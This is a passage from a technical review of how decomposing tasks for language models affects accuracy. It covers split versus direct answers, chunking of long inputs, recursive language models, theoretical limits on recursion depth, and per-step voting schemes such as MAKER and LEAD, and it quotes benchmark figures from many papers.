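Madhwal and colleagues attribute most disagreements between direct and split answers to missing knowledge. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its answer using sub-questions in one call, both were wrong in 67.1% of cases. Splitting corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 17.6%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly the same. Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation, because splitting a question doesn't add any facts, and a model that has to guess will often guess differently the second time. But the 67.1% covers every disagreement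 in which both answers were wrong, whatever the reason. The Punjab question is one of the published examples, so the figure probably includes some ambiguous questions, and it may also include failed composition steps.

Comparing a model's direct answer with the answer it gives after splitting the question is a useful way to find confident mistakes. On one set of questions, checking whether the two disagreed caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The comparison worked less well for GPT-5.1, catching between 32% and 63% of errors on four sets. It can't catch a mistake that appears in both answers.

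Contradictory sub-answers at least show that something needs checking. Ought's placebo program sometimes received contradictory replies based on different paragraphs of a paper. Its rule gave priority to an explicit statement that there was no placebo, then to a statement that there was one. The 98% accuracy is evidence for the rule, but it is little evidence of how a model would have settled the conflict. Some papers report several trials, only some of which keep participants unaware of their treatment, so two contradictory replies can each be right about a different trial.

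In one published trace, a program recovered from a wrong sub-answer. It was analyzing a trial that compared an antibiotic with a placebo in identical bottles. One model call returned the wrong answer that participants could tell which they were getting, so one line of reasoning ended in "unclear". A separate check of every paragraph found the placebo, and the program gave the right answer.

There is little direct evidence of how well models resolve contradictions without such rules. OpenAI's labelers agreed less about merged summaries when the input summaries were incoherent, which suggests the problem is hard for people too. In the letter lists, a visibly faulty sub-answer sometimes led the model to solve the whole problem again.

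### Correct answers that a step ignores

In the four placebo trials where the answering step had a paragraph mentioning a placebo, the model clearly failed to use what it received. Some of the small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* made a related error by stopping one step too early. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they answered "Denmark", the right answer to the first sub-question.

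*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including larger ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced only partly correct reasoning on some questions, even when it used the right number of steps. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models got up to 18% of two-step questions wrong after answering both sub-questions correctly.

Yu and colleagues examined 251 cases in which a model had all the facts but seemed to miss the question. In 72%, the model had lost an intermediate result, attached a fact to the wrong event or made a similar mistake. In the other 28%, its reasoning was largely correct and the problem was the format or the scoring.

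Training can make a model better at using the knowledge it has. Yu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct final answers to questions involving two or four facts. Its failure rate on questions involving four or seven facts fell from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the separate facts hardly changed. Training it to imitate written reasoning raised the rate to 77%.

A model that uses its sub-answers more also passes on more of their mistakes. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test, an inserted mistake changed the answer more than three times as often with separate calls as with chain of thought. This helps supervision because the steps a person can check have more influence on the result, but a mistake that nobody catches is also more likely to reach the final answer.

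## Very long inputs: splitting once, splitting twice, and training models to recurse

Splitting matters most for inputs that a single call handles badly or can't hold. The simplest arrangement, a tree of depth 1, combines all the leaf answers in one composition step. Experiments with this tree show the benefits and drawbacks of splitting once, and later experiments allow two or three levels.

### Three ways to lose part of the answer

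Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a formula for the loss from one level of splitting. It expresses the share of the best possible score that the system keeps as a product of three factors:

share kept = T × C × W

T is the share of the score that a perfect composition step could reach from ideal leaf answers, meaning the best the leaves could give. It falls below 1 when the solution depends on connections between chunks that no leaf answer can capture, so it measures lost context. C compares the real composition step with the perfect one when both receive the ideal leaf answers. W compares the real step's score on the actual leaf answers with its score on the ideal ones, so it measures the damage from leaf errors.

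If T is 0.9, C is 0.95 and W is 0.8, the system keeps 68% of the score. Defining each loss as minus the natural logarithm of its factor lets us add the losses. Here they are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, which total 0.38, and most of that comes from leaf errors (W).

The formula holds by definition, because multiplying the three ratios cancels the intermediate scores. Unlike the formula of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, it does not assume that one wrong leaf ruins the result. If the composition step rejects a wrong answer, W stays close to 1.

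To predict when splitting helps, Xu and colleagues also assume that a single call's loss grows faster than linearly with text length, and that each chunk adds at most a fixed amount to the split system's loss. Under these assumptions, splitting must do better beyond some length, even with a weaker model. But because the loss is logarithmic, the score shrinks exponentially when the loss grows linearly with length, as it does when every node must be right. Splitting could therefore start to outperform a single call at a length where both have practically failed.

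### 128,000 tokens in one call or in chunks

Xu and colleagues tested the assumption about single calls on two tasks, using inputs from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models had to look up the value for a key in a random list, or find a number by its rank, such as the second smallest. GPT-4o looked up every key correctly at every length. Llama 3.1 70B did so up to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000. On the number search, accuracy fell from 67% to 33% for GPT-4o and from 71% to 11% for GPT-4o mini, with most of the drop beyond 32,000 tokens. The assumption therefore holds for some models near the limit of their context windows, but not for GPT-4o on the lookup task.

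They then compared single calls with splitting on six tasks of 128,000 tokens. These are accuracies, except that open questions use F1 and summaries use ROUGE, which both measure words shared with a reference text:

| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, best split | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
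| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the number search, both of these models did better with splitting than GPT-4o did in a single call. The table slightly overstates the benefit of splitting because it uses the best of seven chunk sizes for each task. Llama's multiple-choice score varied between 0.15 and 0.46 across those sizes with no clear pattern, so part of that gain may be luck.

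Splitting failed on the masked-character task, in which a script hides one speaker's name and the model has to infer it from the dialogue. Llama's accuracy rose from 4% with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 17% with chunks of 64,000, almost the same as its 18% in a single call. This rise is consistent with lost context, since larger chunks keep more of the clues together. But even with the whole script, the models got about four in five of these questions wrong, so splitting did not cause most of their errors.

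Repeating 1,000 tokens of text between neighboring chunks did not help. Llama's accuracy on masked characters did not change, and its score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with chunks of 16,000 tokens. The missing clues were evidently not just across a chunk boundary.

A medium chunk size often worked best. Llama scored 0.44 on open questions with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 0.63 with 16,000 and 0.41 with 64,000. Small chunks separate related facts, while large ones pose the same difficulties as a long input. For all three models tested, trying each size on five documents was enough to find the best one for open questions.

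The number search also shows that the every-node formula can greatly underestimate how often a system succeeds. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, the system made 128 leaf calls. GPT-4o mini found the right number in a single 1,000-token list only 71% of the time. If all 128 calls had to be right, the system would almost never succeed, but it succeeded 49% of the time. Most chunks do not contain the number being searched for, so a mistake in one of them seldom affects the answer.

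### What a leaf has to return

A leaf can answer its question correctly and still give the composition step nothing useful. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the system splits the list into two chunks, one with 3, 8 and 20 and the other with 5, 9 and 11. The answer is 5. If each leaf receives the original question, the leaves correctly return 8 and 9, and the composition step cannot get 5 from those. If each leaf returns its two smallest numbers instead, the composition step receives 3, 8, 5 and 9 and can find the 5.

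In the experiments, a separate planner model, Qwen2.5 72B, read the original task and wrote instructions for the leaves and the composition step, including the change from one number to two. These instructions gave clearly better results than a plain prompt that asked each leaf to solve the task for its own chunk. Xu and colleagues count the difference as a failure to combine answers well. In this example, though, the composition step doesn't cause the failure, because the information is already missing from its input.

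The same rule works at any depth. If every composition step also passes the two smallest numbers it receives to the next level, and each call is correct, a tree with ten levels loses no more information than a tree with one. No such rule exists for summaries, because nobody can specify in advance which details will matter.

### Recursive language models

Xu and colleagues fixed the shape of the tree in advance, whereas a recursive language model decides how to split the input while it works. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) introduced the design. Software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, where the model can run code and get back the printed results. The main model, called the root, receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short excerpt, and instructions for using the session.

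The root then writes code, which might print a few lines, search for a keyword, or cut the text into hundreds of pieces and call a model on each in a loop. The software runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It adds the code and only the beginning of any printed output to the root's context. The root continues until it marks an answer as final. That answer can be a variable, so it can be longer than anything the root could write in one call.

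This differs from OpenAI's book summarizer in two ways that affect errors. The root can return to the source text at any time, so it can recover details that a sub-answer omits. Ordinary code can also do some of the combining, such as counting labels, which avoids copying mistakes like those in the letter lists.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four tasks. The root had to answer questions about software repositories, answer research questions from 1,000 documents, and complete two tasks with long lists of short questions. In OOLONG, the model has to work out the type of nearly every question in the list and then report totals or comparisons. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition, which requires work on nearly every pair. These are the scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls:

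| System | Repositories | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Python session, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Python session, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

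The single call scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token window. Much of the improvement on long inputs came from the Python session rather than recursion. Without any sub-calls, the system scored 88 on the documents, where a few passages contain the answer and a keyword search can find them. Sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG, where the model has to understand every line. Zhang and colleagues report that without sub-calls, the root had to classify the questions by keywords.

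The comparison with compaction is less fair than it looks. To save money, the compaction system wrote its summaries with GPT-5 nano, an even smaller model, and used GPT-5 only for the final answer.

A poor choice of split can cancel the benefit of recursion. On LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% in a single call and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Its scores rose sharply in logic and chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in math and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the prompt also explained how to split the problems, math rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0%, and the overall score to 65.6%. The depth limit was the same with and without the explanation, so the low scores in those two subjects came from how the model used recursion, not from the number of levels.

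Recursion can also hurt when the input is short enough for one call. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared recursive language models with single calls to the same model on the full OOLONG dataset and on LongBench-v2, a collection of questions about long documents. Below 131,000 tokens, the recursive models often scored lower. But Zhang and colleagues had found that recursion helped GPT-5 on inputs above about 16,000 tokens in their three list and search tasks. The length at which splitting starts to help therefore depends on the model and the task, as it did for the letter lists.

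### Two levels with DeepSeek and Kimi

With one level of sub-calls, each sub-call is an ordinary model call. With two, a sub-call can open its own Python session, split its piece of the input and call further models. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) tested this with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on two tasks, OOLONG and retrieving a "magic number" hidden in unrelated text.

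| Model and task | Single call, no Python session | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, retrieval | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but each score comes from a single run on 20 samples, so one sample is worth five points. With two levels of recursion instead of one, DeepSeek got three fewer retrieval samples right and Kimi got the same number. On OOLONG, which gives partial credit for near misses, scores fell by the equivalent of less than two samples for DeepSeek and one for Kimi. Differences this small would be unsurprising even if both depths worked equally well.

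DeepSeek's fall from 20 correct retrievals in single calls to 14 with two levels is harder to attribute to chance. But the two-level setup adds the Python session as well as the recursion, so the session could have caused part of the loss. The OOLONG inputs also had at most about 65,000 tokens, and Kimi did well at that length without splitting.

DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because the scoring program accepted only a strict format. Wang checked the outputs and found that the model had reached the answers but wrapped them in long explanations. The 0% therefore doesn't measure the model's reasoning, and the rise to 42.1% is not evidence that recursion improved it, although Wang says the rise confirms Zhang and colleagues' results.

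Formatting errors caused failures in the recursive runs too. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer, rather than the answer itself. A program could detect and correct many of these errors, as with the unmatched brackets in GPT-3's arithmetic.

Another failure looks like lost context. One retrieval question asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", and with two levels DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Physicists call these magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. A sub-call that received the question without the text might well answer this way. The word "unknown" may be a placeholder that the test software never filled in, though the single calls worked despite it.

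The clearest drawback of deeper recursion was the time it took. DeepSeek's average retrieval took 3.6 seconds in a single call, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two. In one OOLONG run with two levels, it spent over 12 minutes comparing how often two labels occurred. Its token use on retrieval, however, fell from 25,200 with one level to 20,100 with two. Wang attributes the delays to many calls made one after another, some of which rechecked answers the model already had.

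### Up to three levels with larger samples

Zhang and colleagues' original experiments allowed one level of sub-calls. A version of their paper revised in 2026 has a larger test, with limits of up to three levels:

| Root model | Levels allowed | Repositories | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
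| GPT-5 | 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's average score over the four tasks rose with depth, from 67 with one level to 70 with two and 71 with three. Most of the gain was on OOLONG-Pairs, which had only 20 questions. The changes in its repository score amount to four questions or fewer if that test had 50 questions, as the even-numbered scores suggest. Average cost did not rise steadily with depth. On the 1,000-document task, it fell from $0.99 per question with one level to $0.51 with three.

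Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse on average with more levels. Its average fell only from 43 to 41 when the limit rose from one level to two, but this small change combines a large gain with a large loss. On the 1,000-document task, its correct answers rose from about 67 to about 102 out of 150. This task had the most questions, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On OOLONG, its score fell from 48 to 26 over 50 tasks, which is probably also a real effect.

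They attribute the losses to syntax errors, mistakes in code that stop it from running. Qwen3-Coder made far more of these than GPT-5. With more than one level, the sub-calls also write code, so each can fail this way too. The explanation is plausible and fits the compounding models, since deeper recursion adds steps with a new kind of error. But the count of syntax errors comes from runs with one level, and the explanation doesn't account for the gain on the documents.

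A run can also use fewer levels than the limit allows. A root with three levels available can still make only ordinary calls, so these results compare runs by the depth allowed rather than the depth used. A test of whether errors compound would have to record how many levels each run used and compare runs on equally hard questions.

This larger test shows that the effect of a second level depends on whether the model can do the extra work reliably and whether the task needs it. The test does not support the claim that a second level generally harms the answer.

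### What depth adds in theory

The mixed results from a second level raise the question of what depth is for. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) answers with proofs about which problems a system could solve if it never made a mistake. The paper's model can issue a call, which opens a fresh context for a subtask, and a return, which closes that context and passes only the answer back. The software sets the parent's context aside until the answer arrives. The proofs limit any single context to about S tokens but allow any number of contexts to wait.

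| System | Problems it can solve with contexts of about S tokens |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | Those that take about S steps |
| Summarizing in a single context | Those that need about S units of memory |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about S units of memory |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to about 2 to the power of S steps |

Recursion to a fixed depth is more powerful than a plain chain of thought, but no more powerful than a single context that the model keeps summarizing. If the depth is limited to three, for example, at most four contexts exist at any moment, including the root's. Together they hold at most 4S tokens, so one context four times as long could store everything and do the same work. Constant factors in context length don't matter in this kind of theory.

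Without a limit on depth, the waiting contexts can together take up far more memory than any single context of similar length. The construction in the proof may need a depth that grows exponentially with S and may repeat many calls.

One or two levels can still help in practice despite this result. Zhang and colleagues' system scored 58 on OOLONG-Pairs with one level, while compaction scored 0.1. The theorem assumes a summary that keeps exactly what later steps need, which real summaries often don't. It also assumes that a context can hold the whole input, whereas recursive language models were designed for inputs that don't fit. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't reduce how much text a call has to read to find a hidden fact.

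The theoretical advantage also appears at depths where errors would compound the most, and the proofs don't account for these errors. If an answer had to pass through 1,000 levels and each kept it correct 99.9% of the time, it would still be correct at the end only 37% of the time without repairs.

Yang and colleagues accept that a mistake in a subtask can corrupt the final answer, especially in a deep recursion, but argue that a chain of thought with the same number of steps would run the same risk. They add that recursion offers some protection because each return discards the reasoning behind the answer, so mistakes in that reasoning can't mislead the parent or later subtasks.

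The reply is fair when the alternative is an equally long chain, and it fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier errors in the context make new ones more likely for models that don't reason first. It is weaker when a single call or a shallower tree could solve the problem in fewer steps. Discarding the reasoning also means that a parent that receives only "No" has no evidence of whether the subtask went wrong.

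### Models trained to split and return

Most models in these tests followed written instructions to recurse, without training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had acted as the root. Before training, they had to correct many of the examples, because Qwen3-Coder had misused one command for giving a final answer in 16% of its turns and another in 13%. They trained Qwen3-8B only on the root's part of the work, reasoning that a leaf call is an ordinary question. Training raised its scores on the four test tasks by a median of 28%, although the training runs came from other tasks.

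Yang and colleagues tested trained models on searches that need many levels of recursion. In one experiment, the model had to decide whether any assignment of true-or-false variables satisfied all the conditions in a puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to set one variable, call itself on the simpler puzzle that remains, and try the opposite value if that fails. Each nested call adds a level. The training puzzles had up to 30 conditions, and the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50.

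| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Trained recursive model | 98% | 95% | 64% |

The trained model did only slightly better than guessing on the hard puzzles. Compounding errors may explain the decline from 95%. If a puzzle has no solution, a false "Yes" from any branch of the search makes the final answer wrong. Larger puzzles may also make each step harder, and the two causes can't be separated using only the final scores. The other rows don't show what recursion contributed either, because those models had no special training for the task.

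Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a second experiment, on a 4×4 Go board. They trained three copies of a very small model to work out whether the player to move could force a win. All three learned from the same searches, but in different formats. One copy saw each search as one long chain of thought, another as a single context that erases finished work and keeps summaries, and the third as recursive calls. Each copy's score was the share of test positions for which it reproduced the entire search correctly.

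| Format | Searches like those in training | Longer searches | Longest context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

Here errors did less damage in the recursive format than in the alternatives, given the same problems and the same amount of training, but the recursive format still failed on most of the longer searches. The result also shows that the theorem about power predicts little about learning, because the single context with summaries was far less accurate in practice than it could be in principle.

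The three formats differed less in their final answers than in the validity of the searches behind them. On familiar positions, all three gave the right winner at least 96% of the time, counting right answers that came from an invalid search. When a right answer counted only if a program could verify the search as a proof, the scores were 81.6% for chain of thought, 90.6% for the single context and 96.9% for recursive calls.

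Yang, Li and colleagues tested length and depth separately in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026). Their small models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some functions call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can take thousands of tokens to work out. They trained one model on the complete solutions as chains of thought, and another on the same solutions one call at a time, with only the current subproblem visible to it.

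For the length test, the training solutions had at most 595 tokens:

| Length relative to the longest training solution | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model's accuracy soon fell to about 10%, roughly what it would get by guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy fell much later, but faster than a constant error rate per token would predict. At that rate, 98.6% accuracy at around 2.25 times the training length would imply about 97.5% at four times, but the measured accuracy was 92.4%. In the longest group, some subproblems were longer than any in training. Excluding the expressions that contained them raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%,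 so unfamiliar subproblems caused part of the decline.

For the depth test, the models were trained on solutions with up to ten nested contexts, including the root, and then tested on expressions with more than twice as many. The recursive model remained highly accurate, while the chain-of-thought model got steadily worse. This is the most direct evidence that a model can handle more levels of nesting than it was trained on without a large rise in errors.

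The researchers attribute the difference to shortcuts. In one test, they planted a shortcut in the training data by making the final answer always match a value earlier in the written solution. The chain-of-thought model could copy that value without doing the calculation, but the recursive model couldn't see it when it produced its answer. Both scored 100% as long as the pattern held. When the researchers broke the pattern, the chain-of-thought model scored 7.0% and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model scored 87.3%. Five other planted shortcuts had similar effects.

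Withholding context therefore improved accuracy here, just as separate calls protected models from misleading cues in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. But the expressions suit this method because each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, unlike a scene from a novel or a script with a masked character. Training a model to return correct answers can't supply clues missing from its input.

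## Voting at every step: a million-step puzzle without an error

Most of the systems described so far ran each step once, but a system can also run each step several times and keep the answer that wins a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first. With only one attempt per move, even 99.9% accuracy on each move would have left practically no chance of success.

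### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is just over a million for 20 disks. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading models in earlier tests usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same drop in single calls even when the prompt gave an explicit rule for every move. The results fit a steady accumulation of small random errors.

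Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the previous move, the position of every disk and a simple strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The call returns the move and the new positions, and the next call starts from those, so the process is a chain of over a million steps rather than a tree.

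The software discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, such as a missing disk, and calls the model again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a buried disk as movable, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept going over them until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

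The remaining replies count as votes. The software keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other.

### The chance of winning the vote

Suppose a call is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes. Any particular order of those votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

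pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If votes at different steps are independent, the chance that all s steps are right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At 99% accuracy per call, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and the formulas give these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0% | 1 |
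| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Each additional vote in the lead makes an error at any step about 99 times less likely, so it allows for about 99 times as many steps. To finish s steps with probability t, the lead has to be about

ln(s / −ln t) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s.

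The same arithmetic applies to trees whose steps can be voted on. At 99% accuracy per node, all 224 nodes in the earlier example are right 10.5% of the time. Voting on each node until one answer leads by 2 votes would raise that to 97.7% and take about 460 calls.

Voting takes little computation only when the steps are small. If each call produced 1,000 moves instead of one, at 99% accuracy per move, a reply would almost never be entirely right. Solving the whole puzzle with the same required lead in votes would then take about 23,000 times as much computation.

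### The formula and the actual run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a random sample of moves right, and found that error rates stayed stable as they added disks. By their formula, GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of 3 votes at each step for a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle. That implies an error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per call. At one error in 1,000 calls, a lead of 2 would succeed 35% of the time and a lead of 3 would succeed 99.9% of the time.

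The full run needed at least 3.1 million calls. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models, thousands of dollars below the others. The reasoning models cost more per token, so they would have been more expensive even without any errors. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper than GPT-4.1 mini, but its online service was less reliable.

A single success can't confirm a probability of 95% or 99.9%. The number of steps still undecided after each round of voting is better evidence for the formula, because it fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

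The evidence that errors were independent is weaker. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. Each run had about ten errors, so most errors don't recur on the same moves. But if one move in 100,000 were reliably difficult, the sample would probably have included none, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

The full run had some difficult moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long replies and repaired their formatting, and red-flagging lowered it. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In two published wrong replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. But the replies listed the resulting positions differently, so the software counted them as votes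 for different answers.

### Steps where the wrong answer wins

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of 3, and 16% of those that require a lead of 4.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap sides on a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and had it make one move per call. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model's error rate had been at most 8% on any move, but in Checkers Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each color, it got some moves wrong more than half the time.

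| Method | 143 moves | 168 moves | 195 moves | Tokens used for 195 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| Voting with a lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples match. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the software chooses the current move by a vote among those predictions. The extra context can greatly improve accuracy. On its hardest move in one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

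These results are a serious objection to splitting a task as finely as possible, but they do not fully test MAKER, because the voting in the table had no red-flagging. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red flags would catch errors a model makes consistently. Yet on the two difficult moves they show for o4-mini, the main mistake was dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones, which left the board one cell short. A program that counted the cells would have rejected those replies, just as MAKER's software rejects a position with a missing disk.

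LEAD has the same weakness when the first replies all agree on a wrong move. In GPT-5.2's longest puzzle, with 17 checkers of each color, this happened so often that the system would almost never have succeeded with its usual settings. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first replies to 70, drawn from a fixed pool, and the system then succeeded 80% of the time. They also found that the hard moves were largely different for different models, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these failures.

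### How much a shared mistake costs

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of three is worth when the correlation between their errors is ρ:

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three voters are worth only 1.5 independent ones. But correlation alone doesn't determine whether more votes will help. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a shared cause of error limits what voting can achieve if and only if that cause can make the voters worse than chance.

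*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voters that usually err independently but sometimes share a failure that raises all their error rates at once. Suppose each of nine voters is wrong 1% of the time, except in the 1% of cases where a confusing input raises this to 60%. The majority is then wrong in about one case in 136. If the voters had the same average accuracy but always erred independently, the majority would be wrong in about one case in 8 million. With shared failures, adding voters would make the majority wrong slightly more often, because it would err in nearly every confusing case.

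Voting also can't select the right answer if none of the candidate answers is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined the errors of a three-way vote on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. In 83.1% of those errors, all three candidates were wrong.

### When the model has to find the steps

MAKER received its strategy in the prompt. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post about the project by Cognizant, whose AI lab led it, describes the system as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle without a language model, but they chose it to test whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time.

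In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to work out for itself how to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. One call split a problem into two simpler ones and specified how to combine their answers. The system then split the simpler problems in the same way, to a maximum depth of 5. It generated several candidates for every split, every answer to a problem that wasn't split further, and every step that combined answers, and other calls voted for the best one. As the number of votes rose, accuracy reached 100% on five-digit problems and about 95% on six-digit ones, well above the accuracy of a single call.

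The multiplication experiment is closer to recursive decomposition than the Towers of Hanoi is, and it shows that voting can protect splits and merges from errors, as well as leaves. But the maximum depth stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether more levels would have made errors more common. A model can also recall from its training a standard method for breaking multiplication into exact smaller problems.

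Less familiar tasks are harder to split. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the overall goal but choose steps that are wrong, incomplete or in the wrong order, and reports that these errors become more common as plans get deeper. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) tries to choose steps that suit voting, where a program can compare the outputs of several agents, but this helps only if the steps solve the task.

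A wrong result can also distort every later vote. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) splits a sales-tax decision into five subtasks. A wrong first classification can bias the choice of jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Repeating those later calls won't help much, because each repetition starts from the same wrong classification.

### Why the method does not carry over to summaries

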